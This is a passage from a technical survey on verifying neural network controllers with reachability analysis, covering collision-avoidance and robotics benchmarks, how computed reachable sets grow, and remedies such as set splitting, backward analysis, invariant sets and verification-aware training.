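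The pilot is allowed to choose g/4, so the falsified verdict shows that the benchmark's claim is false at −22.5, even though all three tools returned "verified" for the middle rule. At −19.5, neither rule leads to a violation, but checking two sequences of choices does not prove the claim for every allowed sequence.

The rule that moves the aircraft closer is worst for the next second but need not be worst overall. The acceleration changes the altitude and climb rate that the network receives next, which can change its advice. A pilot who approaches quickly may trigger a stronger advisory and then have to accelerate away at g/3, while one who approaches more slowly may keep a weaker advisory for longer and end up closer. The same effect occurs in the one-neuron loop with a varying gain. Choosing the gain that makes x largest at each step brings x to 1 and keeps it there, while a smaller first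 gain allows x to reach 1.5.

Julian and Kochenderfer describe how a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late can change the system's later advice. The system tells an aircraft slightly below an intruder to descend, but the pilot is still climbing and passes above the intruder. The system then tells the pilot to climb, just as the pilot starts to descend. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft are too close. In their analysis, limiting the system to one reversal restored the safety proof.

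To cover all the choices in the case without a delay, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 3.65 million cells. They used Reluplex, a neural network verifier, to find every advisory possible in each cell, which took 175 CPU-hours. For each advisory, they then bounded the altitudes and climb rates reachable under the whole range of accelerations. They proved that aircraft starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation are always more than 100 feet apart vertically when that loss occurs. The proof failed when they allowed accelerations of up to g/2.

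This proof does not conflict with the competition's violations. The competition's scenario starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and requires vertical separation during the next ten seconds, when they are still horizontally apart, so its falsified cases are not collisions. The remaining case at −19.5 may be small enough to settle by trying every sequence. JuliaReach took 0.02 seconds for one sequence, so all 59,049 would take about 20 minutes at that speed, provided the network gives the same advice throughout each computed set. The result would still cover only three accelerations per advisory, not the full range.

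*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead builds on an earlier proof that certain advisories are safe in each situation, whatever the pilot does within stated limits. It then checks that the network selects only those advisories. This check does not have to include the pilot's choices or the aircraft's motion, and the resulting guarantee can hold without a time limit.

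### Covering the values in between

Meyer and colleagues also extend their sensitivity method to parameters whose effect can change direction. The user needs a lower and an upper bound on each sensitivity. The method uses the sign of the midpoint between these bounds to select corners, then widens the resulting box enough to cover sensitivities of the opposite sign.

In the one-neuron loop with a constant gain, the slope of x(2) with respect to a lies between −4 and 2. The midpoint is negative, so the method treats x(2) as mostly decreasing and widens the result by 2 on each side to allow for the positive slopes. This gives [−2, 2], which is sound but four times as wide as the true set [0, 1]. Splitting the gain range at 0.5 makes corner runs exact on both halves, because the slope is 2 on the lower half and never positive on the upper half. The published theorem assumes smooth equations,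 but the same reasoning works here if the bounds include the slopes on both sides of the ReLU's kink.

The guarantee holds only if the sensitivity bounds are correct. Narvaez-Aroche, Packard and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-to-Stand Movement*, applied the method to a powered leg brace and its user, with a conventional feedback controller. Their model has six state variables and twelve parameters, which are masses, inertias, lengths and centre-of-mass positions. If all twelve were uncertain, the parameter box would have 4,096 corners, whereas the sensitivity method needs at most twelve runs for each time of interest. They estimated the bounds by sampling parameters and then searching for values that violated the estimates. They point out that this search can miss violations, so the resulting boxes carry no formal guarantee. Interval analysis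 can guarantee sensitivity bounds, but they found those bounds too loose to be of much practical use.

Another approach is to divide the parameter box and compute an over-approximation for each piece. Branch and bound divides only the pieces that remain undecided. Suppose we want to prove that x(2) never exceeds 1.2 in the one-neuron loop with a constant gain. Interval arithmetic over all gains gives an upper bound of 2, so we halve the interval. The half [0, 0.5] passes with a bound of 1, while [0.5, 1] needs further division. Repeating this leaves five pieces, all of which pass:

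| Gains | Upper bound on x(2) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | 1.094 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 |

Dividing the whole interval into pieces as small as the smallest of these would take 16 pieces. A verifier that already splits ranges of network inputs can split parameter ranges the same way if its model of the closed loop takes the parameters as inputs.

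Splitting a parameter range for the whole run is sound only if the parameter is constant. Otherwise, its value can move from one piece to another. For example, if we divide the gains at 0.6 and let the gain vary within each piece, the largest values of x(2) are 1.1 and 1.2. Neither analysis includes a gain of 0.5 followed by 1, which gives x(2) = 1.5. For a varying parameter, the analysis has to include all the pieces at every step.

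Each piece also needs a bound, because a few test points can miss some of the network's behavior. In a separate example, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of a small car on a hill into 341,523 cells and tried 100 random points in each to find the network's possible actions. Sampling missed one action in one cell. The verifier ReluVal found every action in 73 seconds, less than half the time sampling took.

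### What corner runs are good for

A corner run that violates the specification disproves the claim, because the corner is one of the allowed cases, so corners are useful places to start looking for failures. In the competition, JuliaReach started the airplane benchmark from the highest value of every state variable and found a violation within seven control periods, in about 2 seconds. It did the same for the "more robust" double pendulum controller and found a violation within eighteen periods, in 0.4 seconds. These are corners of the starting set, but corners of the parameter box can also be used to find violations.

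A successful simulation under a "worst-case" disturbance is weaker evidence than that label suggests. Julian and Kochenderfer studied a car that must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They simulated a disturbance that always opposed the car's commanded acceleration, and across 10,000 random starts the car reached the top for disturbances below 0.5. Their reachability proof covered disturbances only up to 0.25. Looseness in the proof accounts for at least part of the gap, but the simulations do not establish that the true limit is 0.5, because a push that helps the car at one moment could change the network's later actions and cause a failure that constant opposition doesn't.

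A single test can cover very little of a parameter box. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji, 2026), for example, simulates a cable-driven robot for leg rehabilitation, in which a neural network adds a small corrective torque to the output of a conventional controller. The main test of parameter errors raised three masses, three inertias and three lengths in the equations of motion by 10 percent together for four seconds. The network reduced the average tracking error by 39 percent, from 21.2 to 12.9 millimetres. If each of the nine quantities could be 10 percent too high or too low, the box would have 512 corners, and this test used one of them.

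Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji then changed the masses, inertias or lengths separately, up or down by 5, 10 or 20 percent. The controller with the network completed 12 of these 18 runs without a joint exceeding its limits, compared with 13 for the conventional controller alone. The controller with the network completed all six runs with changed inertias but only three of the six with changed masses. Many of the failures followed reductions in mass or length, which the original test did not include. The length results are harder to interpret because shortening the links put parts of the planned path out of reach for any controller.

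## How fast do reachable sets become uninformative?

A computed reachable set can widen for two reasons. The machine's possible states may spread out, for example because gusts push different runs apart, and this spread limits what any tool can prove. The tool may also add states that no run visits and carry them into the next control period. The growth from these extra states varies from tool to tool and can make a stable loop appear to diverge within ten steps.

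A computed set becomes uninformative when it can no longer show whether the system meets its specification, because it overlaps the forbidden region or extends beyond the goal although no true run does. How wide a set can be before this happens depends on the specification. One competition benchmark, TORA, is a cart on a spring whose four state variables must stay between −2 and 2. In another, a cart that balances a pole must bring its position and the pole's angle to within 0.001 of zero. A set 0.1 wide can prove the first specification but is too wide to prove the second.

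Simulations help separate the two kinds of growth, because every simulated run lies inside the true set. If the runs spread almost as widely as the computed set, the growth is mostly real. If they stay close together, either the tool added the extra width or the simulations missed the worst runs. A proof by a more precise tool can show which.

### A formula for growth

Let r(k) be the radius of the computed set after k steps, meaning half its width. In the simplest model, each step multiplies the radius by a factor λ and adds a fixed amount ε:

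r(k+1) = λ r(k) + ε

The amount ε covers the disturbance and any approximation error that does not depend on the width of the set. For λ other than 1, the solution is

r(k) = λᵏ r(0) + ε (λᵏ − 1)/(λ − 1)

If λ is below 1, the effect of the starting set fades and the radius settles at ε/(1 − λ). Halving ε then halves the final radius. If λ is exactly 1, the radius grows by ε per step.

If λ is above 1, the radius grows exponentially. For a loop that starts from a single known state, halving ε still halves the radius at every step, but the radius then reaches any given size only about ln 2 / ln λ steps later, which is 7.3 steps for λ = 1.1 and one step for λ = 2. A tighter bound on the wind therefore lengthens the provable horizon very little when λ is large.

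Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a continuous-time version for tools that move the faces of a box. If e(t) is the largest distance between a true run and the faces of the box, then

e(t) ≤ eᶜᵗ e(0) + (ℓᵤ e_N + ℓ_w e_W)(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c

Here e_N is the largest error in the network's bounds, and e_W is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and the limits of W. The constants ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the plant responds to the control input and the disturbance. The rate c has the same role as λ. When c is negative, the effect of the starting set dies out, and when c is positive, growth is exponential. The theorem assumes a controller that responds continuously, without sample-and-hold.

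### A stable loop that appears to diverge

Take a plant with one state and a disturbance of at most 0.01:

x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w

Without control (u = 0), the true reachable set itself grows. Starting from zero, its radius is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty, so no sound tool can return a smaller set.

Now suppose the network outputs exactly u = −0.5x. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.6x + w, and the true radius never exceeds 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. A tool that bounds the plant and the network jointly finds this result. A tool that bounds them separately adds the range of 1.1x, which has radius 1.1r, to the range of u, which has radius 0.5r. Its growth factor is 1.6:

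| Step | True radius | Separate bounds, w up to 0.01 | Separate bounds, w up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 1.82 | 0.91 |

If x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, separate bounds prove the specification for seven steps. The computed set at step 7 is about 18 times too wide but still fits within these limits, and at step 8 it no longer fits. Halving the disturbance adds about 1.5 steps by the formula, which extends the proof from seven whole steps to eight.

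A stronger controller makes the computed radius grow faster when the bounds are separate. With u = −x, the true factor drops to 0.1 and the true radius stays below 0.0112, but the computed factor rises to 2.1 and the computed radius reaches 15 after ten steps.

The simplest estimate of the continuous rate c has the same weakness. Harapanahalli and colleagues show that c is at most the plant's own rate plus ℓᵤ times a bound on the network's slope. This bound ignores the slope's sign, so for the plant x′ = x + u with u = −3x, the estimate is 1 + 3 = 4 even though the loop contracts at rate −2. A positive estimate therefore does not prove that the computed boxes will grow.

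Everett and colleagues measured how much separate bounds enlarge the computed set for a double integrator, in which a small network sets an object's acceleration once per second. They defined the error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. After five steps without disturbance, two methods with separate bounds had errors of 654,556 and 70,218. The larger error means the box was on average about 800 times too wide in each direction, which is a factor of 3.8 per step.

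Joint bounds reduced the error to 1,590 for ReachLP and to 207 for Reach-SDP, a slower method based on semidefinite programming. ReachLP's error still amounts to an excess factor of about 2.1 per step, so joint bounds removed only part of the growth. All the methods became less accurate with each step. The most accurate variant, Reach-SDP with the starting set split into 16 parts, had an error of 12 but proved the specification, so a set with 13 times the true area was tight enough for that task.

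### Turning boxes

The computed bounds for a loop with several state variables can lose accuracy even if a tool bounds every step perfectly. Suppose each step rotates the plane of two variables by 45 degrees, as an undamped oscillator does in suitable units when sampled eight times per cycle. A square with corners at (±1, ±1) becomes a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around the diamond has a half-width of √2. The next step rotates this larger box, and the smallest upright box around the result has a half-width of 2.

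After eight steps, the true set has rotated a full turn, back to the original square, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Every enclosure was the tightest possible box, so all of this growth comes from the wrapping effect.

Smaller steps make the box wider by the end of a full circle. If each step turns the set by 5 degrees, the box widens by only 8.3 percent per step, but a full circle takes 72 steps and ends with a box about 319 times too wide. As the steps shrink, this factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. A tool that encloses the set in a box each time the network reads the state therefore loses more accuracy per second when the network reads the state more often.

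Moderate damping may not offset the growth in the computed boxes. If each 45-degree step also shrinks the set by 20 percent, the true width falls to 17 percent of its original value after eight steps, but the computed width grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value. The computed boxes shrink only if the loop shrinks the set by more than 29 percent per step.

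*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a method that computes reachable sets one step at a time. It bounds the plant's nonlinear functions above and below with piecewise linear functions, then combines these bounds with the network in a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem that can represent ReLU neurons exactly. Minimizing and maximizing each state variable gives a box that contains the reachable states at the next step. The paper warns that repeating this calculation can give a coarse result, however precisely the program represents the network.

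Moving the faces of a box continuously also loses accuracy. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even with the exact minimum and maximum on every face, the error of the final box can be proportional to the width of the starting set.

### Disturbances add terms to merge

A zonotope can follow the turning square without error, because each step only turns its two generators. But an independent disturbance on each variable adds two generators per step, so a tool that allows 20 has to start merging them at the tenth step. Merging some of them into a box brings back the wrapping effect for that part of the set.

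The number of new generators does not depend on the size of W, so halving the disturbance halves the length of its generators but does not postpone the first merge. If the tool merges the shortest generators first, the loss of precision is small at first. It matters once the loop or the tool's own errors stretch the merged part over many later steps.

The network also adds terms. The quadrotor benchmark has no disturbance, but its network has 192 hidden neurons and runs 50 times, so approximating each neuron with one error term can create 9,600 terms in a single analysis. A tool that limits the number of generators must merge most of them.

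### Why the loss can be sudden

So far λ has been constant. In practice it rises with the width of the set because the bounds on the network loosen, and even a slightly wider set can introduce error at neurons whose bounds were exact. Take a ReLU neuron whose input is centred at 1. Its linear bounds are exact while the input's radius is at most 1. At a radius of 1.25, the upper bound is up to 0.225 too high, and at a radius of 2 it is up to 0.75 too high.

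For smooth neurons the gap between the linear bounds grows roughly with the square of the width while the set is small. We can add such a term to the stable loop with factor 0.6:

r(k+1) = 0.6 r(k) + r(k)² + ε

The radius can settle only if the equation r = 0.6r + r² + ε has a solution, which requires ε to be at most 0.04. The table starts from zero and compares a disturbance just above this limit with one below it:

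| Step | True radius, ε = 0.05 | Computed radius, ε = 0.05 | Computed radius, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0.093 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.099 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.635 | 0.100 |
| 27 | 0.125 | 1.246 | 0.100 |

With ε = 0.05, the computed set widens slowly for 20 steps, then almost quadruples in width over the next seven. A user who stopped at step 15 would see a set twice as wide as necessary and might expect similar growth over the next 15 steps. With ε = 0.03, the computed radius settles at 0.1, close to the true value of 0.075, and the proof can continue for any number of steps.

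In this model, reducing the disturbance near the limit gains far more steps than the ln 2 / ln λ that the constant-factor formula predicts. Once the set is wide, however, λ is large and that formula describes the remaining growth better.

The width of the starting set has a similar limit. With no disturbance, the computed set shrinks to zero if its starting radius is below 0.4 and grows without bound if it is above. The true reachable set shrinks from any starting radius.

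The theorem of Harapanahalli and colleagues contains the same feedback. Its constants c, ℓᵤ and ℓ_w are worst cases over the whole region the boxes have covered, so as a box widens, it can start to widen faster. Wrapping and merging contribute to this feedback because any width they add also loosens the bounds on the network, and looser bounds create longer error terms for the next merge.

Reachable sets for nonlinear plants can lose accuracy in the same way. Jafarpour and colleagues analysed a bicycle model over 1.5 seconds. Their method with joint bounds was more accurate than the faster alternative at first, but later lost this advantage. They attribute the decline to the bounds on the plant's derivatives, which became less accurate over time.

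Sensor errors also widen the range of inputs to the network at every reading, even when the set of states is narrow. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) argues that approximate sets can then accumulate so much error that a tool fails to certify a safe controller.

### Raising the disturbance on a hill

The mountain-car experiment of Julian and Kochenderfer is useful here because it varied the size of the disturbance. The car's position p and velocity v change at each step according to

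p⁺ = p + v
v⁺ = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The network sets u to −1, 0 or 1, and the disturbance δ lies between −w and w, so w = 0.25 allows disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full power. The car may start at any position from −1.2 to 0.6 with any velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, and the specification requires every run to reach the hilltop at p = 0.6.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof held up to w = 0.25, and their simulations with an opposing disturbance succeeded below w = 0.5. They also ran 10,000 simulations with a fresh random disturbance at each step, and the longest time to reach the top did not change with w. They explain that the random disturbances average out to zero. Random testing would therefore have given no sign that a disturbance half as strong as the engine mattered.

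Part of the effect of w is real, because an opposing disturbance lengthens the stretch on which the car can stall. Without a disturbance, the engine at full power can overcome gravity on the right-hand slope only from p = 0.31 upward, and below that point the car needs momentum. An opposing disturbance of 0.25 moves this point to 0.37, and one of 0.5 moves it to 0.42.

The method rounds the reachable set outward to whole grid cells, which makes the computed set larger than the true one. If the states reachable from a cell overlap that cell, it stays in the computed set forever. Even one such cell prevents the method from proving that every run reaches the top, however small the overlap is. A disturbance of 0.25 widens the velocity range by only 0.000375 per step in each direction, but on a slope where the car barely moves, that can determine whether the computed set leaves a cell.

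Julian and Kochenderfer expect that smaller cells would narrow the gap between 0.25 and 0.5, so the figure of 0.25 depends on the grid as well as on the car and the network. The decision problem that the network learned to solve already allowed for larger random disturbances, with equal probability given to δ = −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

Everett and colleagues tested ReachLP on a quadrotor model with six state variables, allowing noise of up to 0.005 in the dynamics and 0.001 in the measurements. They found that its boxes gave "meaningful bounds" for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds. They did not check the boxes against a specification, so the result does not show whether they are narrow enough for a particular task, such as flying through a gap.

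### Failures with no disturbance at all

Several reachable sets in the 2026 competition became uninformative even though W contained only zero and every plant parameter was exact. Sasaki and colleagues report verdicts and run times rather than a series of set widths, but results on three benchmarks still indicate where the tools lost accuracy.

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance between them, where n is 0.001027. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft are 99 metres apart and the approaching one moves at 0.396 m/s. This is only 0.007 m/s below the limit of 0.403 m/s, so a computed set that is even slightly too wide exceeds it. JuliaReach proved the specification after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which raises this margin to about 0.2 m/s.

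Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The specification cannot fully explain it, because CORA's developers report that their reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulated runs appear stable, and computing that set does not involve the specification. The growth must come from the calculation with the network and the plant. Since the plant is linear, the more likely source is the bounds on the network and their interaction with the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues had earlier verified the same speed limit from four separate starting sets in about a quarter of a second.

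The quadrotor benchmark more clearly separates real growth of the reachable set from growth added by the computation. Six of the drone's twelve state variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA proved this for the full starting set in 33 seconds, so the true reachable set fits inside the goal. CROWN-Reach also proved it, in 58 minutes, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004.

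That box is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so covering the full starting set would take 10¹² such boxes. At 10 seconds per box, the analysis would take about 300,000 years. The result is probably sensitive to width because JuliaReach used polynomials of only first order in the starting state. The error from leaving out curvature grows roughly with the square of the width, so it is about 10,000 times smaller for a box 100 times narrower. As in the model with the squared term, a narrow starting box may keep the reachable set below the width at which errors begin to reinforce one another.

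The cart-pole benchmark has an unusually fast controller and an unusually strict target. The network reads the state every 0.02 seconds, and between 8 and 10 seconds the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the tools' results more conservative. CORA proved the specification only after its developers reduced each starting range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for a benchmark labeled "Balancing", which is apparently the same one. There are no listed results for the other two tools.

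The growth formula indicates how little error such a task allows. The position and angle can start as far as 0.1 from zero, and the network reads the state 400 times before the 8-second mark. If the loop shrinks deviations just fast enough to bring 0.1 down to 0.001 in that time, it multiplies them by about 0.9886 per reading. A tool that enlarges the set by 1.2 percent at each reading then cancels the contraction. If the tool instead adds a fixed error at each reading, that error must stay below about 0.00001, because the set settles at 87 times the error added per reading. The real loop may contract faster and allow somewhat more error. On their own, 400 enlargements of 1.2 percent multiply the width by 118, whereas at one reading per second they would add only 10 percent in 8 seconds.

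## What keeps reachable sets tight over long horizons?

Much of the width a tool adds depends on how wide the set already is, so the most common remedy is to split the set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Users can also shorten the chain of steps, prove that the loop never leaves some region, or train a controller that is easier to bound. A disturbance makes all of this harder because it keeps widening the set during the run, but many experiments on these remedies include no disturbance.

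### Splitting the set

The previous section modelled the growth of a computed radius by r(k+1) = 0.6 r(k) + r(k)² + ε, where the squared term stands for the looseness of the network's bounds. With no disturbance (ε = 0), a starting set of radius 0.6 grows without limit. If we cut the set in half, each half has a radius of 0.3, which falls to 0.27, then 0.235, and keeps shrinking towards zero. The two results together cover every run from the original set.

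With ε = 0.05, the computed radius passes 1 by step 27 even when the loop starts from a single known state. Splitting the starting set cannot prevent this, so the tool has to keep splitting sets during the run. Suppose it halves the set at every step, moves both halves forward and encloses the results in one interval. The squared term becomes (r/2)², and the radius settles at 0.137, close to the true value of 0.125. The largest ε for which the radius settles rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

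Halving the range of each of n state variables gives 2ⁿ pieces, which is 16 for a car with four state variables and 4,096 for the competition's quadrotor. Graphics processors can analyse many pieces at once. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, tested this on a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where halving every variable would give about 10¹² pieces. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces increased the run time only from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds, but it narrowed the computed range of the hand's horizontal position by just 13 percent, leaving it about 1.5 times as wide as the range of 100,000 simulated runs.

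Choosing the right variables to split can matter more than the number of pieces. In a long quadrotor analysis, Shen and Chou's computed sets had a median volume 18.6 times that of the simulated states. Splitting into eight pieces along the drone's three orientation angles reduced this ratio to 6.2. The medians exclude analyses in which the set became infinitely large, and the share of such analyses fell from 42 to 24 percent. The arm and quadrotor analyses both started from uncertain states and had no disturbance during the run.

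### Why a changing disturbance is different

The range of a varying disturbance, like that of a varying gain, cannot be split once for the whole run, because the value can move from one part of the range to another. For example, the overcorrecting car follows x⁺ = −0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and its offset approaches 0.2 metres when the crosswind reverses at every step. Analysing rightward and leftward winds separately gives offsets of at most 0.133 metres, because neither analysis includes a reversal.

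Splitting the disturbance set W into two pieces gives about a million sequences of pieces to cover over 20 steps, so in practice the tool merges the results after each step. Splitting and merging gains nothing for an additive disturbance, because a Minkowski sum already includes every value of w exactly. It can help when w multiplies the state or the control input, because the bounds on a product are tighter over a narrower range.

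In continuous time, splitting W is unsound even for a single control period, unless the model holds w constant until the next reading.

### Where and when to split

In their work on contraction, Harapanahalli and colleagues split a box only if its predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user. At the start of each control period, their program tracks the box for a fraction of the period and extrapolates the change in width to the end. Suppose the box is 0.18 wide, the limit is 0.2, and the width grows by 2 percent in the first tenth of the period. The predicted final width is 0.18 × 1.02¹⁰ = 0.219, so the program returns to the start of the period and halves the box along every state variable. The pieces therefore concentrate in the regions and periods where the set grows fastest.

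Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the program computes new network bounds only down to a chosen level of splitting. Smaller pieces reuse the linear bounds of the box they came from, since those bounds remain valid on every part of it.

Over five control periods for a vehicle with four state variables, splitting the starting set in advance took 4.27 seconds and gave a final box with a volume of 0.803. Splitting during the run took 3.33 seconds and gave a volume of 0.787. Computing separate network bounds for only the first level of pieces reduced the time to 1.58 seconds but more than doubled the volume, to 1.689. On the double integrator, the adaptive method took 0.83 seconds and gave an area of 0.0075, while ReachLP with 16 equal pieces took 3.15 seconds and gave an area of 0.0100.

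Neither test included a disturbance. The error formula from the previous section has separate terms for the width of the starting set, the looseness of the network's bounds and the disturbance. Splitting the states reduces the first two directly. It can reduce the disturbance term only by lowering the growth rate c or the plant's sensitivity to w, both of which are worst-case values over the region each piece covers.

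### Working from both ends

Errors have less time to build up if the forward analysis stops early. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* stops it a few steps before the deadline and covers the remaining steps by working backward from the goal and from the unsafe region. If the last forward set lies inside the set of states from which the loop must reach the goal, the loop will reach it. If that forward set also avoids every state from which the loop may still enter the unsafe region, and no earlier forward set touched that region, the run is safe.

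A larger disturbance shrinks the backward set of states guaranteed to reach a goal and enlarges the backward set of states that may become unsafe. For the loop x⁺ = 0.6x + w with |w| ≤ 0.01, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1 and the unsafe region x ≥ 0.5. One step earlier, the states guaranteed to reach the goal are those with |x| ≤ 0.15, because 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.1. The states that may become unsafe are those with x ≥ 0.817. Doubling the disturbance bound to 0.02 changes the first set to |x| ≤ 0.133 and the second to x ≥ 0.8.

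The tool must also not underestimate the set of states that can become unsafe, or overestimate the set of states that are sure to reach the goal. For the second set, it proposes a box of states and uses forward analysis to confirm that every run from that box ends in the goal.

The FABRIC experiments used three competition benchmarks, with new controllers of three sizes. These are the times for the largest networks:

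| Benchmark | Steps forward + backward | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward analysis checks both the goal and the unsafe region, so its time should be compared with the sum of the two FABRIC times. By that measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster than forward analysis on the unicycle but took about twice as long on attitude control (controlling the orientation of a rigid aircraft). On TORA, the backward analysis added more work than it saved.

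The method allows a disturbance at every step, but the experiments do not test how its size affects the result. In the competition's own versions of these benchmarks, only the unicycle has a disturbance.

### A set that the loop never leaves

A proof of invariance avoids accumulated error altogether because it does not follow the loop through time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, check only the boundary of a box. With f as the closed loop's rate of change, the box is a robust invariant set if

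fᵢ(x, w) ≥ 0 everywhere on the lower face i, for every w in W
fᵢ(x, w) ≤ 0 everywhere on the upper face i, for every w in W

Under these conditions, no disturbance within the bounds can push the state outward through any face. A run can escape only by crossing a face, so every run that starts inside stays inside for all time, even if w changes arbitrarily within its bounds. This is a case of Nagumo's theorem.

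A box in n state variables has 2n faces, so checking whether it is invariant takes only 2n bounds. The immrax tool uses the same bounds to move the faces of a box, but it integrates them over time instead of evaluating them once. If the bounds are exact, a failed check proves that the box is not invariant, but with looser bounds the box may still be invariant.

An invariant set can also complete an ordinary reachability proof. The tool propagates the reachable set until it fits inside the invariant set, which the system then never leaves. If the invariant set lies inside the goal and outside the unsafe region, the system stays safely in the goal forever.

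The face condition assumes that the controller responds continuously. Under sample-and-hold, the state could cross a face before the network receives its next sample. For a discrete-time loop, the corresponding check is that one step maps every state in the set back into the set.

### Why position and velocity need a slanted set

Many machines have no invariant box in their natural coordinates. Harapanahalli and Coogan explain this with the double integrator:

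x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u

Here x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity. In the box where both lie between −1 and 1, an object at the corner (1, 1) is at the right edge and moving right, so it leaves the box whatever u is, because the control input cannot change the velocity instantly. No box with nonzero width in velocity is invariant, because that would require x₂ ≤ 0 on its whole right face and x₂ ≥ 0 on its whole left face. The pendulum has the same problem, since its torque sets the angular acceleration.

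A slanted set can leave out the states that are near an edge and moving towards it. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, define two new coordinates:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = −x₁ − x₂

Substituting the equations of motion gives y₁′ = −y₁ and y₂′ = −2y₂. Each coordinate shrinks independently, so any box around zero in these coordinates is invariant. The box where both coordinates are between −½ and ½ is a parallelogram in position and velocity, with corners at (1, −1.5), (0, 0.5), (−1, 1.5) and (0, −0.5). At the rightmost corner, the object is moving left at a speed of 1.5.

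A disturbance |w| ≤ δ on the acceleration changes the equations to y₁′ = −y₁ + w and y₂′ = −2y₂ − w. On the face y₁ = ½, the largest possible y₁′ is −½ + δ, so the parallelogram remains invariant for any δ up to 0.5. The condition on the other pair of faces holds for δ up to 1.

More faces can give a better set. Harapanahalli and Coogan also consider the hexagon

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1

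which is the original box with its two troublesome corners cut off. On the face x₁ = 1, the third condition forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the object cannot be moving right. The hexagon has three times the area of the parallelogram and, under the same controller, remains invariant for δ up to 1.

To check it, the method treats x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ as three coordinates of a box. It first removes the parts of each face where the third coordinate cannot equal the sum of the other two. Otherwise, the face x₁ = 1 would still include x₂ = 1 and the check would fail.

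### Nested sets, and how small they can be

For a neural controller, *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* suggests choosing the coordinates from the loop linearized near its equilibrium, as in the parallelogram example. Once one set passes the check, moving its faces forward in time gives a sequence of smaller invariant sets, and every run from the first set converges to the smallest. Moving the faces backward in time enlarges the set until the check fails.

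The paper's example has two vehicles and eight state variables. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, a conventional controller steers the follower, and each acceleration has a disturbance of up to 0.005. The first invariant set took 0.38 seconds to verify, and a family of 93 nested sets took 40 seconds.

That first set keeps the leader's position within 0.06 of its equilibrium in each direction, although the network was trained to steer around obstacles whose edges are about 3.4 away. The proof therefore covers the vehicles only once they have settled, and a separate reachability analysis has to cover their approach. Harapanahalli and Coogan's segway proof also covers a small region, with about one hundredth of the volume certified by FI-ODE, an older sampling-based method. They suspect this is because FI-ODE adapts the shape of its set during training, while their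 method fixes the shape beforehand.

The disturbance also sets a minimum size for the invariant set. In the parallelogram's coordinates, an invariant box must allow |y₁| to reach at least δ, because a constant disturbance of δ holds y₁ there. If the specification requires |y₁| to stay below δ, no invariant set can prove that this controller meets it.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

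Engineers usually train a controller first and try to verify it afterwards. They can instead compute its reachable sets during training and penalize large ones:

total loss = task loss + λ × size of the computed sets

The constant λ controls how much weight training gives to keeping the reachable sets tight. Linear relaxations work well here because they give bounds as explicit formulas in the network's weights, so training can use the gradients of those bounds. Training this way can shrink the computed sets either by making the real loop contract more strongly or by making the network easier to bound.

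The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition has no disturbance and includes two controllers, one from standard training and one trained with sets. CORA needed 411.6 seconds and recursive splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one, about 180 times faster.

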